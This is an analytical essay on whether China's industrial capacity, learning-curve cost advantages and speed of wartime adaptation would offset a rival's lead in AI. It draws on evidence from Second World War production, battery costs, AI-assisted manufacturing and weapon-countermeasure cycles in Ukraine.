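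Aircraft shelters may be the most convincing example of civilian capacity that can be put to military use. Over about a decade, China built more than 400 hardened shelters, while the US Air Force built 22 at its bases in the region. Shugart estimates that the Chinese programme used enough concrete to pave a four-lane highway from Washington to Chicago. A civilian construction firm can build an aircraft shelter almost as easily as a car park. Shelters matter in a contest with an AI leader because they force it to use more weapons, or better ones, to destroy the same number of aircraft.

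It is much harder to judge how well the policy would work for complicated weapons. Tobin says Party leaders regarded their response to COVID-19 as a successful test of national mobilisation, but it tested whether people and firms would obey quickly. It did not involve bombed factories or a cut-off of foreign parts, and a car plant would need more than a willingness to follow orders to make jet engines.

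### Weak demand at home

China's factories make more than its people buy. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) attributes China's record trade surplus of $1.2 trillion in 2025 to overproduction and weak consumption. This could be a sign that the manufacturing lead is partly artificial. Funaiole cites a study estimating that Chinese shipbuilders received $91 billion in subsidies between 2006 and 2013, equal to nearly half of their revenue, and state support kept them in business through slumps that closed foreign yards.

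This seems fair as an economic criticism, but it has little bearing on a war. A dry dock works just as well if it has never made a profit. Excess capacity might even be an advantage, because a half-idle plant can take on military orders without giving up other work. Money is more likely to be the problem. A war with the United States would close many of the markets that now buy those exports, and the government would have to pay firms in place of their foreign customers. It could do that for a while by printing money and rationing goods, as most governments do in large wars. This may be a bit easier for China because its households already buy a small share of what the country makes.

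### Blair's objection

Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who commanded American forces in the Pacific and was later director of national intelligence, doubts that all this industry has given China the military it would need to conquer Taiwan. In "The Mirage of China's Military Edge", in the July/August 2026 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, he argues that China can't take the island now and is unlikely to be able to soon. Semafor's *China’s limited defense capacity* reports his view that years of modernisation have only brought China's maritime capabilities level with those of France, Japan and Britain, and that the army generals who dominate its armed forces know very little about war at sea. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Tidligere amerikansk etterretningstopp advarer mot vestlig Kina-hysteri* reports his argument that if Beijing had meant to take Taiwan, it would have built forces that could cross the strait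 fast, but it bought large, expensive aircraft carriers that are mainly good for showing off in peacetime.

Blair's argument is mostly about what China has ordered and who would command it. It usefully qualifies the production figures, because shipyards can build only what the state orders, and having more ships doesn't make commanders better at using them. The argument is strongest against the idea that China could win outright, and much weaker against the idea that it could deny the United States a quick victory, which might take only missiles, hardened airfields and many decoys.

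Shugart's reply disputes the comparison itself. By his count, China has more than twice as many combat ships as France, Japan and Britain combined. He also thinks Blair overlooks civilian shipping. Blair cites a Pentagon report in treating the shortage of amphibious ships as China's main weakness, but the report immediately adds that China's navy trains with civilian ferries to make up for it. Shugart seems right to count the ferries. However, they are big, slow targets with no armour, and exercises can't show how many would get across under fire from drones and missiles.

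A long war would also give China time to correct its choices. An article in War on the Rocks argues that China has a reserve of industrial strength similar to the one that let the United States build more than 20,000 of the landing craft Eisenhower considered decisive in the Second World War. Landing craft are small and simple, so building them is one of the more plausible ways to convert civilian industry to war production. But if Blair is right that military technology now favours Taiwan and the United States, more boats might only give them more targets, and China's drone factories would be more useful to it than its shipyards.

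### Adding the allies

Most of the ratios in this dispute compare China with the United States alone. China accounts for 35% of world manufacturing and the United States for 12%, but the United States, Japan and Germany together account for 22%. South Korea and the rest of Europe would raise that share further.

Funaiole puts South Korea and Japan's combined share of shipbuilding at 38%. Counting them with the United States cuts China's lead from a ratio in the hundreds to about 1.4 to one. Not long ago the two sides were about even. The U.S. Naval Institute's *United States Must Improve Its Shipbuilding Capacity* gives China 46.59% of the market and the other three a combined 46.62%, with South Korea at 29.24%, Japan at 17.25% and the United States at 0.13%.

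The allies' position is getting worse, though. South Korea and Japan had 58% of the market a decade ago. Chinese yards took more than four fifths of new orders in 2026, so the allies' share will probably keep falling as those ships are finished. The allies' yards and factories are also within range of Chinese missiles, unlike most American ones. They add to America's industrial base only if their governments agree to join the war, or at least to supply the United States. Japan and South Korea would have to decide in the first days of a crisis, knowing that China could strike them for helping.

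## Why do costs fall for whoever produces most?

A country that has already made a lot of something can usually make the next one for less. If this holds for weapons, China's larger output makes its later drones and ships cheaper than its rivals'. In a war, the labour saved would matter more than the money, because workers who need half as many hours per drone can build twice as many in a month. Faster production shortens the time the AI leader needs to field weapons or the time its rival needs to respond.

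### Wright's law

In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the cost of aeroplanes against the number the factory had built so far. On logarithmic scales the result was roughly a straight line. People now call this Wright's law and usually write it as:

cost of unit n = C1 × n^(−b)

C1 is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply costs fall. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the saving per doubling, known as the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b).

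The traditional figure for aircraft is 20%, which makes b about 0.32. If the first drone costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. A producer with 10 times its rival's cumulative output has about 48% of the rival's unit cost, and one with 100 times has about 23%. The percentage advantage depends only on the ratio, so it is the same for a producer that has made a million drones to its rival's 100,000 as for one that has made 100 to its rival's 10.

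According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Wright applied the formula to the average labour cost of all the aircraft built so far, not to the cost of the latest one. If the average follows the formula, the latest unit in a long production run costs about 68% of the average, but the ratio between two producers' costs stays the same.

Costs could fall for several reasons. Wright's list included workers getting better at their jobs, fewer changes to disrupt them, set-up time spread over more aircraft, and better tools that let less skilled people do the work. Engineers may also redesign the product to make it easier to build, and suppliers may lower their prices as their own output grows. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve.

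That caution was sensible, because some of these savings don't come from learning. Savings from learning depend on how much a producer has made in total and ought to last if output falls, whereas economies of scale depend on how much it makes each month and disappear when output falls. Cheap inputs, such as steel or motors, require no experience, so a new factory nearby can get them from its first day. China's cheap materials for robotic arms are mostly an advantage of this kind.

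### Evidence from American war production

The B-17 bomber is a striking example. In *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina studied the Boeing plant in Seattle that built almost all of the company's B-17s. The five it delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each, not counting engines and weapons. By August 1944 the average had fallen to 15,316 hours. A simple Wright curve fitted to these data gives a 28% saving in labour per aircraft for each doubling of cumulative output.

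Mishina gives most of the credit for this to the managers who kept parts moving. The average time work spent in the building fell from about a month and a half in late 1942 to half a month in 1944, and a plant designed for 75 bombers a month eventually delivered 362. Practice on the shop floor explains the improvement poorly, because many of the craftsmen who had built the early B-17s enlisted or became supervisors, and by early 1944 Boeing employed about 16,000 women, few of whom had done factory work for more than a year or two. New equipment doesn't explain it either, because 96% of the wartime investment was in place by the end of 1942.

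Then Boeing cut production, and the hours went back up. The 100 bombers it delivered in December 1944 took 21,357 hours each, although cumulative output was still rising. Mishina concludes that the plant had learned by stretching itself to make more than ever before, and that repetition alone taught it little. (The plant was also converting to another bomber at the time, which may have caused some of the confusion.)

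Economists long treated the Liberty ships, standard cargo ships that American yards built by the thousand, as the cleanest evidence of learning. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) examined the records of Calship, a large Los Angeles yard. Its first Liberty ship took 273 days and 1.73 million hours of labour, while its last took 48 days and 474,857 hours.

Calship began that first ship while much of the yard was still under construction, so the early ships were bound to be slow to build. The money approved for its 14 building berths and supporting facilities was only a third of its eventual investment. Later sums paid for bigger cranes, more welding equipment and larger workshops for assembling sections away from the berths. Thompson shows that the major additions followed new government orders, so it is hard to argue that managers had merely learned from experience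 what to buy.

Quality fell as well. More than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, some disastrous, partly because incentive payments encouraged fast and careless welding. The more productive a yard was when it built a ship, the more likely the ship was to crack. After accounting for all this, Thompson found almost nothing left for learning to explain. A latecomer with enough money for cranes might therefore catch up with an experienced shipbuilder fairly quickly.

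Estimating how much experience lowers costs in general takes data from more than one bomber plant and one shipyard. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, assembled 152 monthly series on the labour needed for American aircraft, ships and vehicles, plus costs for more than 500 military products and indices of contract prices. In peacetime it's hard to tell whether high output lowers costs or low prices raise output by attracting buyers. During the Second World War, orders depended mainly on what the military needed. Output also rose and then fell, so experience didn't grow in step with time, which makes their effects on costs easier to separate.

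Lafond and colleagues attribute roughly half of the overall decline in costs to experience and half to general improvement over time, which happened regardless of how much a factory had made. They find little sign of economies of scale. If experience is treated as the only explanation, labour per unit fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, in line with Wright's figure. The estimates for contract prices are less certain, because the effect of experience disappears if each type of equipment has its own time trend.

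For a Ford armoured car, the hours kept falling after production dropped from its peak of 400 a month. The opposite happened with the B-17, and Lafond and colleagues say Mishina's result doesn't generalise in their data.

### Evidence from batteries

Batteries are a more relevant example, because small drones run on them and China makes so many. According to IntelliNews' *Battery costs have declined by 99% in the last three decades*, the price of lithium-ion cells fell from $9,200 per kilowatt-hour in 1991 to $78 in 2024. Since 1998, the price has fallen by an average of 19% each time the world's cumulative output has doubled.

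That figure combines learning with everything else that made batteries cheaper. In *Drive Down the Cost*, Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of learning, using car sales and battery data from 13 countries between 2013 and 2020. They estimated each supplier's costs from the prices of the electric cars that used its batteries. After allowing for scale, input costs and industry-wide technical progress, they found a learning rate of 9.2%. According to SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary from Stanford, learning accounted for 42% of the fall in costs and industry-wide technology for 34%.

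The table shows what these learning rates would mean for two producers with very different amounts of experience. The figures for Lafond and colleagues are based on their estimates that exclude general improvement over time.

| Evidence | Saving per doubling | Unit cost with 10 times the rival's experience | With 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional figure for aircraft | 20% | 48% | 23% |
| Lafond and colleagues, labour hours | 14% | 61% | 37% |
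| Barwick and colleagues, car batteries | 9% | 73% | 53% |
| Lafond and colleagues, contract prices | 7% | 78% | 61% |
| Lafond and colleagues, 500 military products | 4% | 88% | 78% |

Ten times the experience might cut a producer's costs by half or by only 12%. The larger savings are in labour hours, which are only part of the total cost but may matter most in a country short of workers.

A state can also use subsidies to help its firms gain production experience. In 2016 China limited its subsidies for electric cars to those with batteries from approved domestic suppliers, including CATL and BYD. SCCEI reports that these suppliers had higher costs than their Japanese and Korean competitors at the time, and that the extra sales helped them cut costs faster than those competitors did. Barwick and colleagues estimate that the same rule would have left China worse off if China had introduced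 it five years later.

### Forgetting and leaking

A manufacturer's experience can fade. Lockheed built 250 of its L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984, at rates that varied from 4 to 42 a year. Labour per aircraft fell to about a sixth of its original level by the 112th, then rose again. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard finds that the best explanation is that the company lost about 4% of its experience each month, which leaves 61% after a year. On his estimates, a year without production would raise the labour needed for the next aircraft by more than a third. Layoffs caused much of this loss, since Lockheed often couldn't rehire the people it had let go. Union rules made it worse, because one vacancy could move as many as ten workers into unfamiliar jobs.

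The evidence from wartime shipyards is weaker. An estimate from 1990, which kingcnut quotes in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, put the loss of know-how at 15 to 25% a month, enough to wipe out nearly all of it within a year. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records and found much less forgetting, possibly none. Forgetting is probably worst when a factory loses workers who carry the knowledge in their heads. The risk is therefore probably greater for a country that builds a stock of missiles and closes the line than for one whose drone factories stay busy with civilian orders.

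Competitors also learn from a firm's experience. Lafond and colleagues cite research on memory chips that found strong spillovers between firms in different countries, while a study of shipyards found only mild ones. Sometimes a firm shares its experience deliberately, as Boeing's Seattle plant did when it helped Douglas and Vega start building B-17s under licence. An American drone maker might get similar help from an ally, and Ukraine may well know more than China about making attack drones in wartime.

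China's know-how would be harder for the United States to get, especially once a war had begun. If Mishina is right that much of a factory's knowledge lies in how managers coordinate the work, no single file contains that knowledge, and hackers would find it harder to steal than a set of drawings.

### Could the AI leader keep resetting the curve?

A state with better AI might try to make its rival's experience worthless by constantly changing designs. New designs set factories back. Mishina reports that the redesign that led to the B-17E made about three quarters of Boeing's tools obsolete. Benkard estimates that only about 70% of Lockheed's experience carried over when it introduced a shorter version of the L-1011, and the first shorter plane needed about 25% more labour than the old model would have.

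When both sides switch to a new drone, the leader loses experience too. Suppose the leader has built 10,000 drones and the rival 100,000. At a 20% learning rate, the leader's drones cost about 2.1 times as much to build. If 70% of each side's experience carries over to the new drone, the leader has the equivalent of 7,000 drones' experience and the rival 70,000. The ratio is still ten to one, so the leader's drones still cost about 2.1 times as much.

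A completely new design would put both sides back at the first unit, and the leader could start earlier. If the leader makes 10,000 units a month and the rival starts six months later at 100,000 a month, the rival overtakes the leader's cumulative output about 20 days after starting. No factory reaches full speed on its first day, but a slower start would delay this by only a few months.

The leader could still afford to redesign its drones often. If it split 100,000 drones evenly among four designs with nothing in common, instead of making them all to one design, the average cost under Wright's version of the law would be about 56% higher at a 20% learning rate, and only about 21% higher at the rate for batteries. That extra cost is worth paying if a single design would be useless once the rival had a jammer for it. The time needed to retool may be a bigger problem than the added cost.

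The leader could avoid most of this by changing only part of the weapon. In the Second World War, American factories mass-produced aircraft to fairly fixed designs and sent them to modification centres, which fitted the equipment that changed more often. Even on the assembly line, Boeing made 1,549 engineering changes to the last three versions of the B-17 while the hours needed to build each bomber fell steeply. A modern drone maker could keep the same airframe and change only the software or the radio.

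A software update might defeat the rival's jammers, but the rival would still know how to make airframes, motors and batteries cheaply. Much of that knowledge would remain useful even if the airframe changed, because a new drone can use the same motors and batteries. To devalue it, the leader would have to change the components as well, and then its own suppliers would have to start again.

### Can AI replace practice?

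AI may help the leader more by reducing the practice a factory needs. If AI could work out in simulation how to make a new drone well, the leader could skip some of the slow and expensive early units.

Chipmaking provides some of the best evidence, because trials are expensive and engineers have many settings to adjust. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (2026) covers atomic layer deposition, a way of building up very thin films. AI agents usually found good settings in 10 to 15 experiments, about as few as human experts need, while an earlier statistical method needed nearly ten times as many. This is impressive for a general-purpose model, but the agents still needed experiments, and their performance varied a lot from run to run.

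*VPEvolve* (2026) describes a system that comes closer to replacing practice, an AI "virtual process engineer" that develops recipes for correcting the patterns chipmakers print on silicon. The system records lessons from each trial and uses them in the next. With ten trials per case, its largest errors were smaller than those of all seven methods it was compared with. This is a learning curve without any physical output, but each trial was a run of commercial software, so the system was not tested on worn machines or bad batches of material.

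Real trials of a manufacturing process are scarce. *Knowledge-guided generative surrogate modeling for high-dimensional design optimization under scarce data* (2026) uses data from 34 real experiments, each with 17 adjustable settings, run to develop a process for etching deep holes in chips. Trying just two values of every setting in all combinations would take 131,072 experiments. The study's model fills the gaps with knowledge that engineers must already have, and a factory that has made millions of similar parts is more likely to have it.

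Simulations can also mislead. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) shows AI agents adjusting a simulated process by themselves, but warns that if the simulation is incomplete, they may choose settings that look plausible but are physically impossible. It says people should check the results in real experiments. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) includes real-world tests in its method for controlling machines that process long sheets of material between rollers. The AI tunes a controller in simulation, tries it on the real machine, works out why the results differ and adjusts the controller, repeating these steps until the real machine performs well enough.

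AI might also take over some of the coordination that Mishina thought important at Boeing. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run a simulated factory with six modules. The agents had no programmed rules for handling failures, but they diagnosed faults, including some that the equipment didn't report. A bomber plant is far more complex than six simulated modules, but AI has improved quickly at harder things than this.

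AI can also help inexperienced workers. In *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025), a first-time user wearing a mixed-reality headset etched a chip with AI guidance and followed the procedure about as accurately as an expert. Such guidance would be useful in a wartime factory full of new recruits. However, one person doing one procedure is weak evidence, and speed matters as much as accuracy on a production line.

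Ordinary factories have had less encouraging results. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used US Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 and found that factories became less productive when they first adopted AI. Those that got through this period saw gains later. Unfinished work piled up in the factories, whereas at Boeing it fell as the company improved. McElheran told MIT Sloan that the disruption is worst for established firms, and most of the big American weapons makers are established firms.

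The AI of 2021 was far weaker than today's, so these losses may be a poor guide to what current models would do. Still, factories have been slow to change. Manufacturers Alliance (2026), an American industry group, describes the near-term effect of AI in manufacturing as "largely evolutionary" and says most firms are trying it on old equipment because uncertainty over tariffs and geopolitics makes them reluctant to build new plants.

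Even if both sides had the same AI, it would help the less experienced side more. In the earlier example, the leader had built 10,000 drones and the rival 100,000. If simulation gave each of them the equivalent of another 50,000, the ratio of experience would fall from 10 to 2.5, and the leader's costs would fall from 2.1 times the rival's to about 1.3 times. China's advantage from practice is therefore probably the part of its manufacturing lead most exposed to AI. Its cheaper motors and larger number of working machines are less exposed, because simulating a factory can't supply either.

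## How quickly have new weapons been countered in Ukraine?

Making drones cheaply is worth little if they no longer work by the time they reach the front. The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence on how long new weapons stay effective, because both sides have introduced many of them since 2022 and urgently needed to counter the other's. But the evidence is patchy, because armies hide their failures and hardly anyone has measured a weapon's success rate before and after the enemy responded.

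### American guided weapons and Russian jammers

The best figures are for American weapons guided by GPS, which Russian jammers on the ground can disrupt. In May 2024 The Washington Post reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments of several of these weapons. Early in 2023, more than half of Ukraine's Excalibur artillery shells hit their targets. The rate fell below 10% over the next several months, and Ukraine stopped using the shells before the end of the year. The assessment relied on direct observation of where shells landed. But Ukraine fired far fewer of them later in the period, and many of those landings weren't observed, so the final rate is uncertain.

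Air-dropped JDAM bombs did better. They surprised Russia in February 2023, but within weeks jamming was making them miss by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. The United States and the manufacturers delivered a more jam-resistant version in May. Russia then stepped up its jamming, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. Each side therefore took roughly two or three months to respond to the other. Even so, the hit rate was above 60% for much of the year, and Ukraine kept using the bombs.

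Public reports made the first counter, the jamming of JDAM bombs, appear to come later than it did. *Jamming JDAM*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that a Ukrainian air force spokesperson praised the bombs' accuracy in March. The jamming became public only in April, when secret American documents leaked.

Russia took about a year to counter the guided rockets that Ukraine fires from HIMARS launchers. The rockets destroyed ammunition depots and command posts in 2022, but by the second year of the war Russian jamming was pushing them off course. According to Defense One (2023), American and Ukrainian forces then modified the launchers, Russia changed its jamming, and the Americans had to look for another fix. One senior Ukrainian official told the Post that the rockets had become "completely ineffective", yet Kyiv still considered them effective despite misses of 15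 metres or more. They may have had different targets in mind. A 15-metre miss hardly matters against a large depot, but a rocket that far off course would miss a pontoon bridge. Ukraine could sometimes restore the rockets' accuracy by first sending drones to destroy the jammers.

Some weapons remained effective. Ukraine received the GBU-39, a small American bomb, in November 2023, and nearly 90% of those it dropped hit their targets. But the assessments ended in April 2024, less than six months later, and Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that worked at the time to become much less effective within a year.

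Russia could respond this fast partly because it had invested in jamming for years before the first Excalibur arrived. It had already done most of the design work and built many of the counters. An AI leader would hope to produce unfamiliar weapons for which its rival has no counters ready.

### Attack drones, from radio to cable

FPV ("first-person view") drones are small attack drones that a pilot steers into the target using an onboard camera. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study from the French think tank Ifri, dates their arrival to early 2023. Both armies were soon jamming the radio link between pilot and drone. During 2023, jammers shrank from truck-sized systems to devices weighing 1 to 30 kilograms, light enough for a single vehicle or squad to carry for protection.

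Yet the drones went on to kill far more people. Kostiuk and colleagues put drones' share of casualties at under 10% in 2022 and more than 70% in 2025. These figures seem to come from an interview with one Ukrainian drone commander, but *America's Drone Delusion* (Bronk, 2025) gives a similar figure of up to 70% in some parts of the front. Meanwhile, drone production grew from tens of thousands a year to millions. Jamming made the average drone less effective, but the increase in production more than made up for it.

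In written testimony to Congress, *Too Critical to Fail*, Patt (2024) reported that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones had about 50% "efficiency", while units that waited for companies to do it struggled to reach 20%. He doesn't define efficiency. If it means the share of drones that hit something, units that reprogram their own would get as many hits from 100,000 drones as the others would from 250,000. Fast software changes would then be worth as much as a factory two and a half times the size.

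In 2024 Russia got round jamming with a much cruder method, controlling its new drones through a thin fibre-optic cable that trailed back to the pilot. The cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to fly, but it leaves no radio signal for the enemy to jam or detect.

Accounts differ on who introduced fibre-optic drones. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Ukraine experimented with them from 2022 but struggled to produce many. The Kyiv Independent credits Russian forces with introducing them. *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, dates Russia's first use to spring 2024 and says that Kyiv at first saw no need for them. Russian sources quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024) say one model was first used in combat on 13 August 2024, in Russia's Kursk region,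 which Ukraine had just invaded. These accounts are consistent if Ukraine built the first prototypes, Russia tried the drones in combat in spring 2024, and large numbers appeared at Kursk. Russia increased production from November.

Eighteen months after Kursk, Ukraine still had no reliable counter to fibre-optic drones. Its units put up rotating barriers of razor wire to cut the cables, and Ukrainian firms built sensors that listen for propellers. These help at particular places, but an army can't string wire along every road. In *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, the Institute for the Study of War lists fibre-optic drones among the weapons in a months-long Russian campaign against Ukrainian supply routes. It thinks the campaign probably enabled Russian advances near Pokrovsk. On 25 February 2026 a fibre-optic drone reached the city of Kharkiv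 for the first time and hit a tree.

AI offers another way round jamming. With onboard terminal guidance, the pilot chooses a target and a small computer steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where the radio link often fails. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) describes one such drone, the Bumblebee, funded by Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Ukraine began using the Bumblebee in early 2025 and had flown it in more than 1,000 combat missions by spring. Russian specialists examined captured ones and warned that the technology would be effective. Jamming the pilot's link during the final approach doesn't stop such a drone, so the defender has to shoot it down or hide the target.

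By mid-2024, however, Russia's Lancet attack drone was already using smuggled Nvidia computing modules for automatic targeting despite sanctions, so Russia did not need a captured Bumblebee to get AI guidance. Both sides had some form of it within about a year of each other.

### Shaheds and glide bombs

Russia began sending Shahed drones against Ukrainian cities in late 2022. Ukraine could shoot them down from the start, and its Western missile systems had a high success rate. But each missile cost more than $1 million and each Shahed between $20,000 and $50,000, so Ukraine was in danger of running out of missiles long before Russia ran out of drones.

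Ukraine did not have an affordable defence against Shahed drones until 2025. Kostiuk and colleagues describe it as a network of microphones, mobile gun teams and cheap interceptor drones. Ukrainian units had been ramming reconnaissance drones with modified FPV drones since 2023, but a defence against Shaheds takes many more sensors and crews because it has to cover whole cities and the approaches to them. Ukraine had a missile that worked against Shaheds almost immediately, but it took more than two years to build a defence it could afford to keep up.

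Russia adapted as well. *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) reports that Russia sent many more of the drones and changed its tactics to avoid Ukrainian defences. In late 2025, Russia was still attacking Ukrainian cities with them almost every night.

Glide bombs have been even harder to counter. Russian jets release these bombs, some weighing three tonnes, from more than 60 kilometres behind the front, and the bombs can destroy deep fortifications. Bronk argues that they did more than drones to drive Ukraine out of key positions in 2024 and 2025, and that Ukraine still had no effective way to reach the jets. Doing so requires modern fighters or long-range air defence missiles, which a workshop cannot improvise as it can a jammer or an interceptor drone.

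| Weapon | First effective use | First counter | Widespread counter | What the weapon could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur shell | By early 2023 | Within months | Later in 2023 | Very little |
| JDAM bomb | February 2023 | Within weeks | By July 2023 | Hit more than 60% of the time for much of the year |
| HIMARS rockets | 2022 | By 2023 | 2023 | Hit large targets |
| FPV with a radio link | Early 2023 | 2023 | During 2023 | Cause heavy casualties, in large numbers |
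| Fibre-optic drone | Spring or August 2024 | Wire barriers, with limited effect | None by February 2026 | Attack supply routes |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Early 2025 (Bumblebee) | No clear one | No clear one | Hit targets after losing its radio link |
| Shahed-type drone | Late 2022 | Missiles, at once | Affordable one by 2025 | Attack cities almost nightly |

### Does a new weapon really last only a few weeks?

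Patt told Congress that a new weapon in Ukraine has about two weeks at peak efficiency before countermeasures emerge. His testimony is one source of the common claim that new weapons there become useless within weeks. He credits his examples to Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at RUSI, but doesn't say which weapons the figure covers or how anyone measured it.

His other figures are questionable too. In his written testimony, he said a Ukrainian radio lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacing, but Defense One (2024) quotes him that same month as saying three weeks. He also testified that the Excalibur's success rate fell from 70% to 6% in six weeks, while Defense One quotes him as saying the fall took "a few months", which is closer to Ukraine's own assessments.

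Other estimates are longer and vaguer. CEPA reports that Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organisation CNA, found that the cycle of new drones and defences against them takes between two weeks and three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko told CEPA that it typically takes a few months and occasionally weeks. Both figures are informed judgments rather than measurements.

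Even if two weeks is right, it describes when a weapon's effect starts to fall, and the JDAM shows how much can be left afterwards. It also matters what kind of change the defender has to make. Honcharuk (2026), in *Time Domain*, divides the work of Ukraine's best drone units into fixes made overnight, improvements to the next batch about every six weeks, and a new generation of equipment about every six months. He was Ukraine's prime minister and now chairs a drone company, so he has an interest in making such units look fast. His figures also describe how often a unit changes its own equipment, which is not the same as how soon the enemy defeats it. Together with the cases above, they suggest roughly these times:

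- Software and tactics take days or weeks. Soldiers can reprogram a radio, move their guns every night or put out decoys without waiting for a factory.
- Small changes to hardware, such as a better antenna or a more resistant guidance kit, take from a few weeks to about three months.
- New hardware takes six months or more. It took most of 2023 for jammers to go from trucks to individual soldiers.
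- Production at scale takes one to three years, as with the defence against Shaheds.

An estimate of "weeks" is about right for software and for the first sign of a counter to a weapon that relies on radio or GPS, but it is far too short for a full counter to a new kind of machine.

The earlier example of repeated rounds between drones and jammers needs some correction, because the rival in it took six months to field each new jammer, while Russia countered the improved JDAM in about two. If the rival took two months and the leader needed one month for each software fix, the leader would be ahead for two months out of every three, instead of six out of seven. If each fix took the leader two months, as most hardware changes would, it would be ahead only half the time.

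### Who gained from Ukrainian inventions?

Ukraine's drone industry is very dispersed. According to Just Security, private firms make about 90% of FPV drones, with no national champions and no guaranteed contracts. The state agency Brave1 helps more than 2,000 young or small firms find money and customers, and some combat units run their own workshops. One of these units, Lasar's Group, began by buying parts from China with $680,000 in cash and assembling drones in a garage. According to Honcharuk, this cut the time between asking for a change and flying the changed drone from months to weeks.

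The drawback is that dozens of teams solve the same problem in different ways. The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, says this had produced "a zoo of incompatible systems" by 2025. A good idea from one brigade doesn't automatically reach the next, and crews trained on one drone may not be able to use another.

Russia relies more on central direction than Ukraine does. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) finds that Ukraine usually innovates first, while Russia copies what works and spreads it through experiments across its military districts. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reached much the same conclusion in 2024 and added that Ukraine couldn't match the scale of Russian production. Russia has still adapted quickly at times. Ruzic reports that the Lancet's makers take feedback directly from operators and respond to problems within weeks.

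The fibre-optic drone is the clearest case of an early inventor losing out to a larger producer. Ukraine had working experiments two years before Russia first used one in combat, but it was still catching up in February 2026. The Moscow Times' *A Revolution in Drone Warfare* (2026) describes engineers at one Ukrainian company testing their first model in the field. However, part of the delay came from Kyiv's mistaken belief that it didn't need the drones, which more factories wouldn't have corrected.

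Ukraine lost its lead in ordinary FPV drones but wasn't overwhelmed. Russia was behind in 2023, then expanded quickly with Chinese technology and was soon hitting Ukrainian positions every day. Ukraine still built more than 2 million FPVs in 2024. Money often limited production. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, the government could afford only about a third of what Ukrainian arms makers could produce.

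Ukraine kept its gains at sea. Its explosive drone boats helped push back a far stronger Russian fleet and reopen Ukraine's export routes. Copying the boats would not help Russia much, because Ukraine has few large warships to sink. A rival with more factories can build many copies of a new weapon, but that does not solve its problem if it needs a defence against the weapon.

Iran designed the Shahed drone, but Russia, which has more industry and is fighting a war, now makes its own version and launches thousands. Iran lost little because it was selling to an ally, but the case shows how quickly a larger producer can become the main user of someone else's design.

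Russia could match many Ukrainian weapons and deny Ukraine a victory by copying and scaling, but its larger output did not win it the war. The Foreign Policy Research Institute judges that Russia narrowed the gap in drones during 2025 but did not achieve a decisive breakthrough. China might do better because it is far ahead of Russia in mass-producing modern weapons.

### Bronk's objection

Ukraine and Russia are also more alike than the United States and China would be if one of them had a large lead in AI. Both depend on Chinese parts for their drones, have help from abroad, and inherited much of their equipment from the Soviet Union. Two sides that draw on the same technology can more easily understand and copy what the other has done. The war is therefore much better evidence of how fast near-equals adapt than of how fast an army could adapt to machines that its own engineers couldn't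 have designed.

Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, has a more specific objection. He argues in Foreign Affairs that small drones dominate in Ukraine because of conditions that a war in the Pacific wouldn't share. The front is about 1,000 kilometres long and thinly manned. Neither side controls the air, neither has managed a large armoured offensive since mid-2023, and both have run short of artillery ammunition. Cheap drones do well there, but mostly within 10 to 20 kilometres of the front.

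A war over Taiwan would be fought mainly in the air and at sea. American forces would have to operate from Guam and other distant bases, and their fighters can fly only about 550 to 950 kilometres before they must turn back or refuel. No small drone could cover such distances, shoot down a ballistic missile or catch a fighter at high altitude. Drones that could fly alongside fighters may cost $20–30 million each, which makes them too expensive to lose in large numbers. Bronk thinks the United States should buy more missiles, aircraft and submarines instead.

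China's purchases support Bronk's view. China has a large drone industry but has given priority to crewed aircraft, warships and missiles. He expects it to have about 1,000 J-20 stealth fighters by 2030. It already has around 60 modern airborne radar planes, while the United States has 16 working ones, all of an old type.

AEI's *The Future of War* agrees that a war with China wouldn't look like Ukraine but warns against dismissing Ukraine's lessons for that reason, since Russia and Ukraine are both powerful countries with serious arms industries. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) points to the war with Iran. The United States dominated the skies, but Iran still launched more than 4,400 drones and 2,200 missiles in 39 days, destroying or damaging at least eight American aircraft and hitting several radars. Control of the air evidently doesn't make drones irrelevant. But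 Iran was firing at targets in its own region, and Guam is much further from China, so this only partly answers Bronk. He also accepts that Taiwan could use hundreds of thousands or even millions of small drones against troops landing on its beaches.

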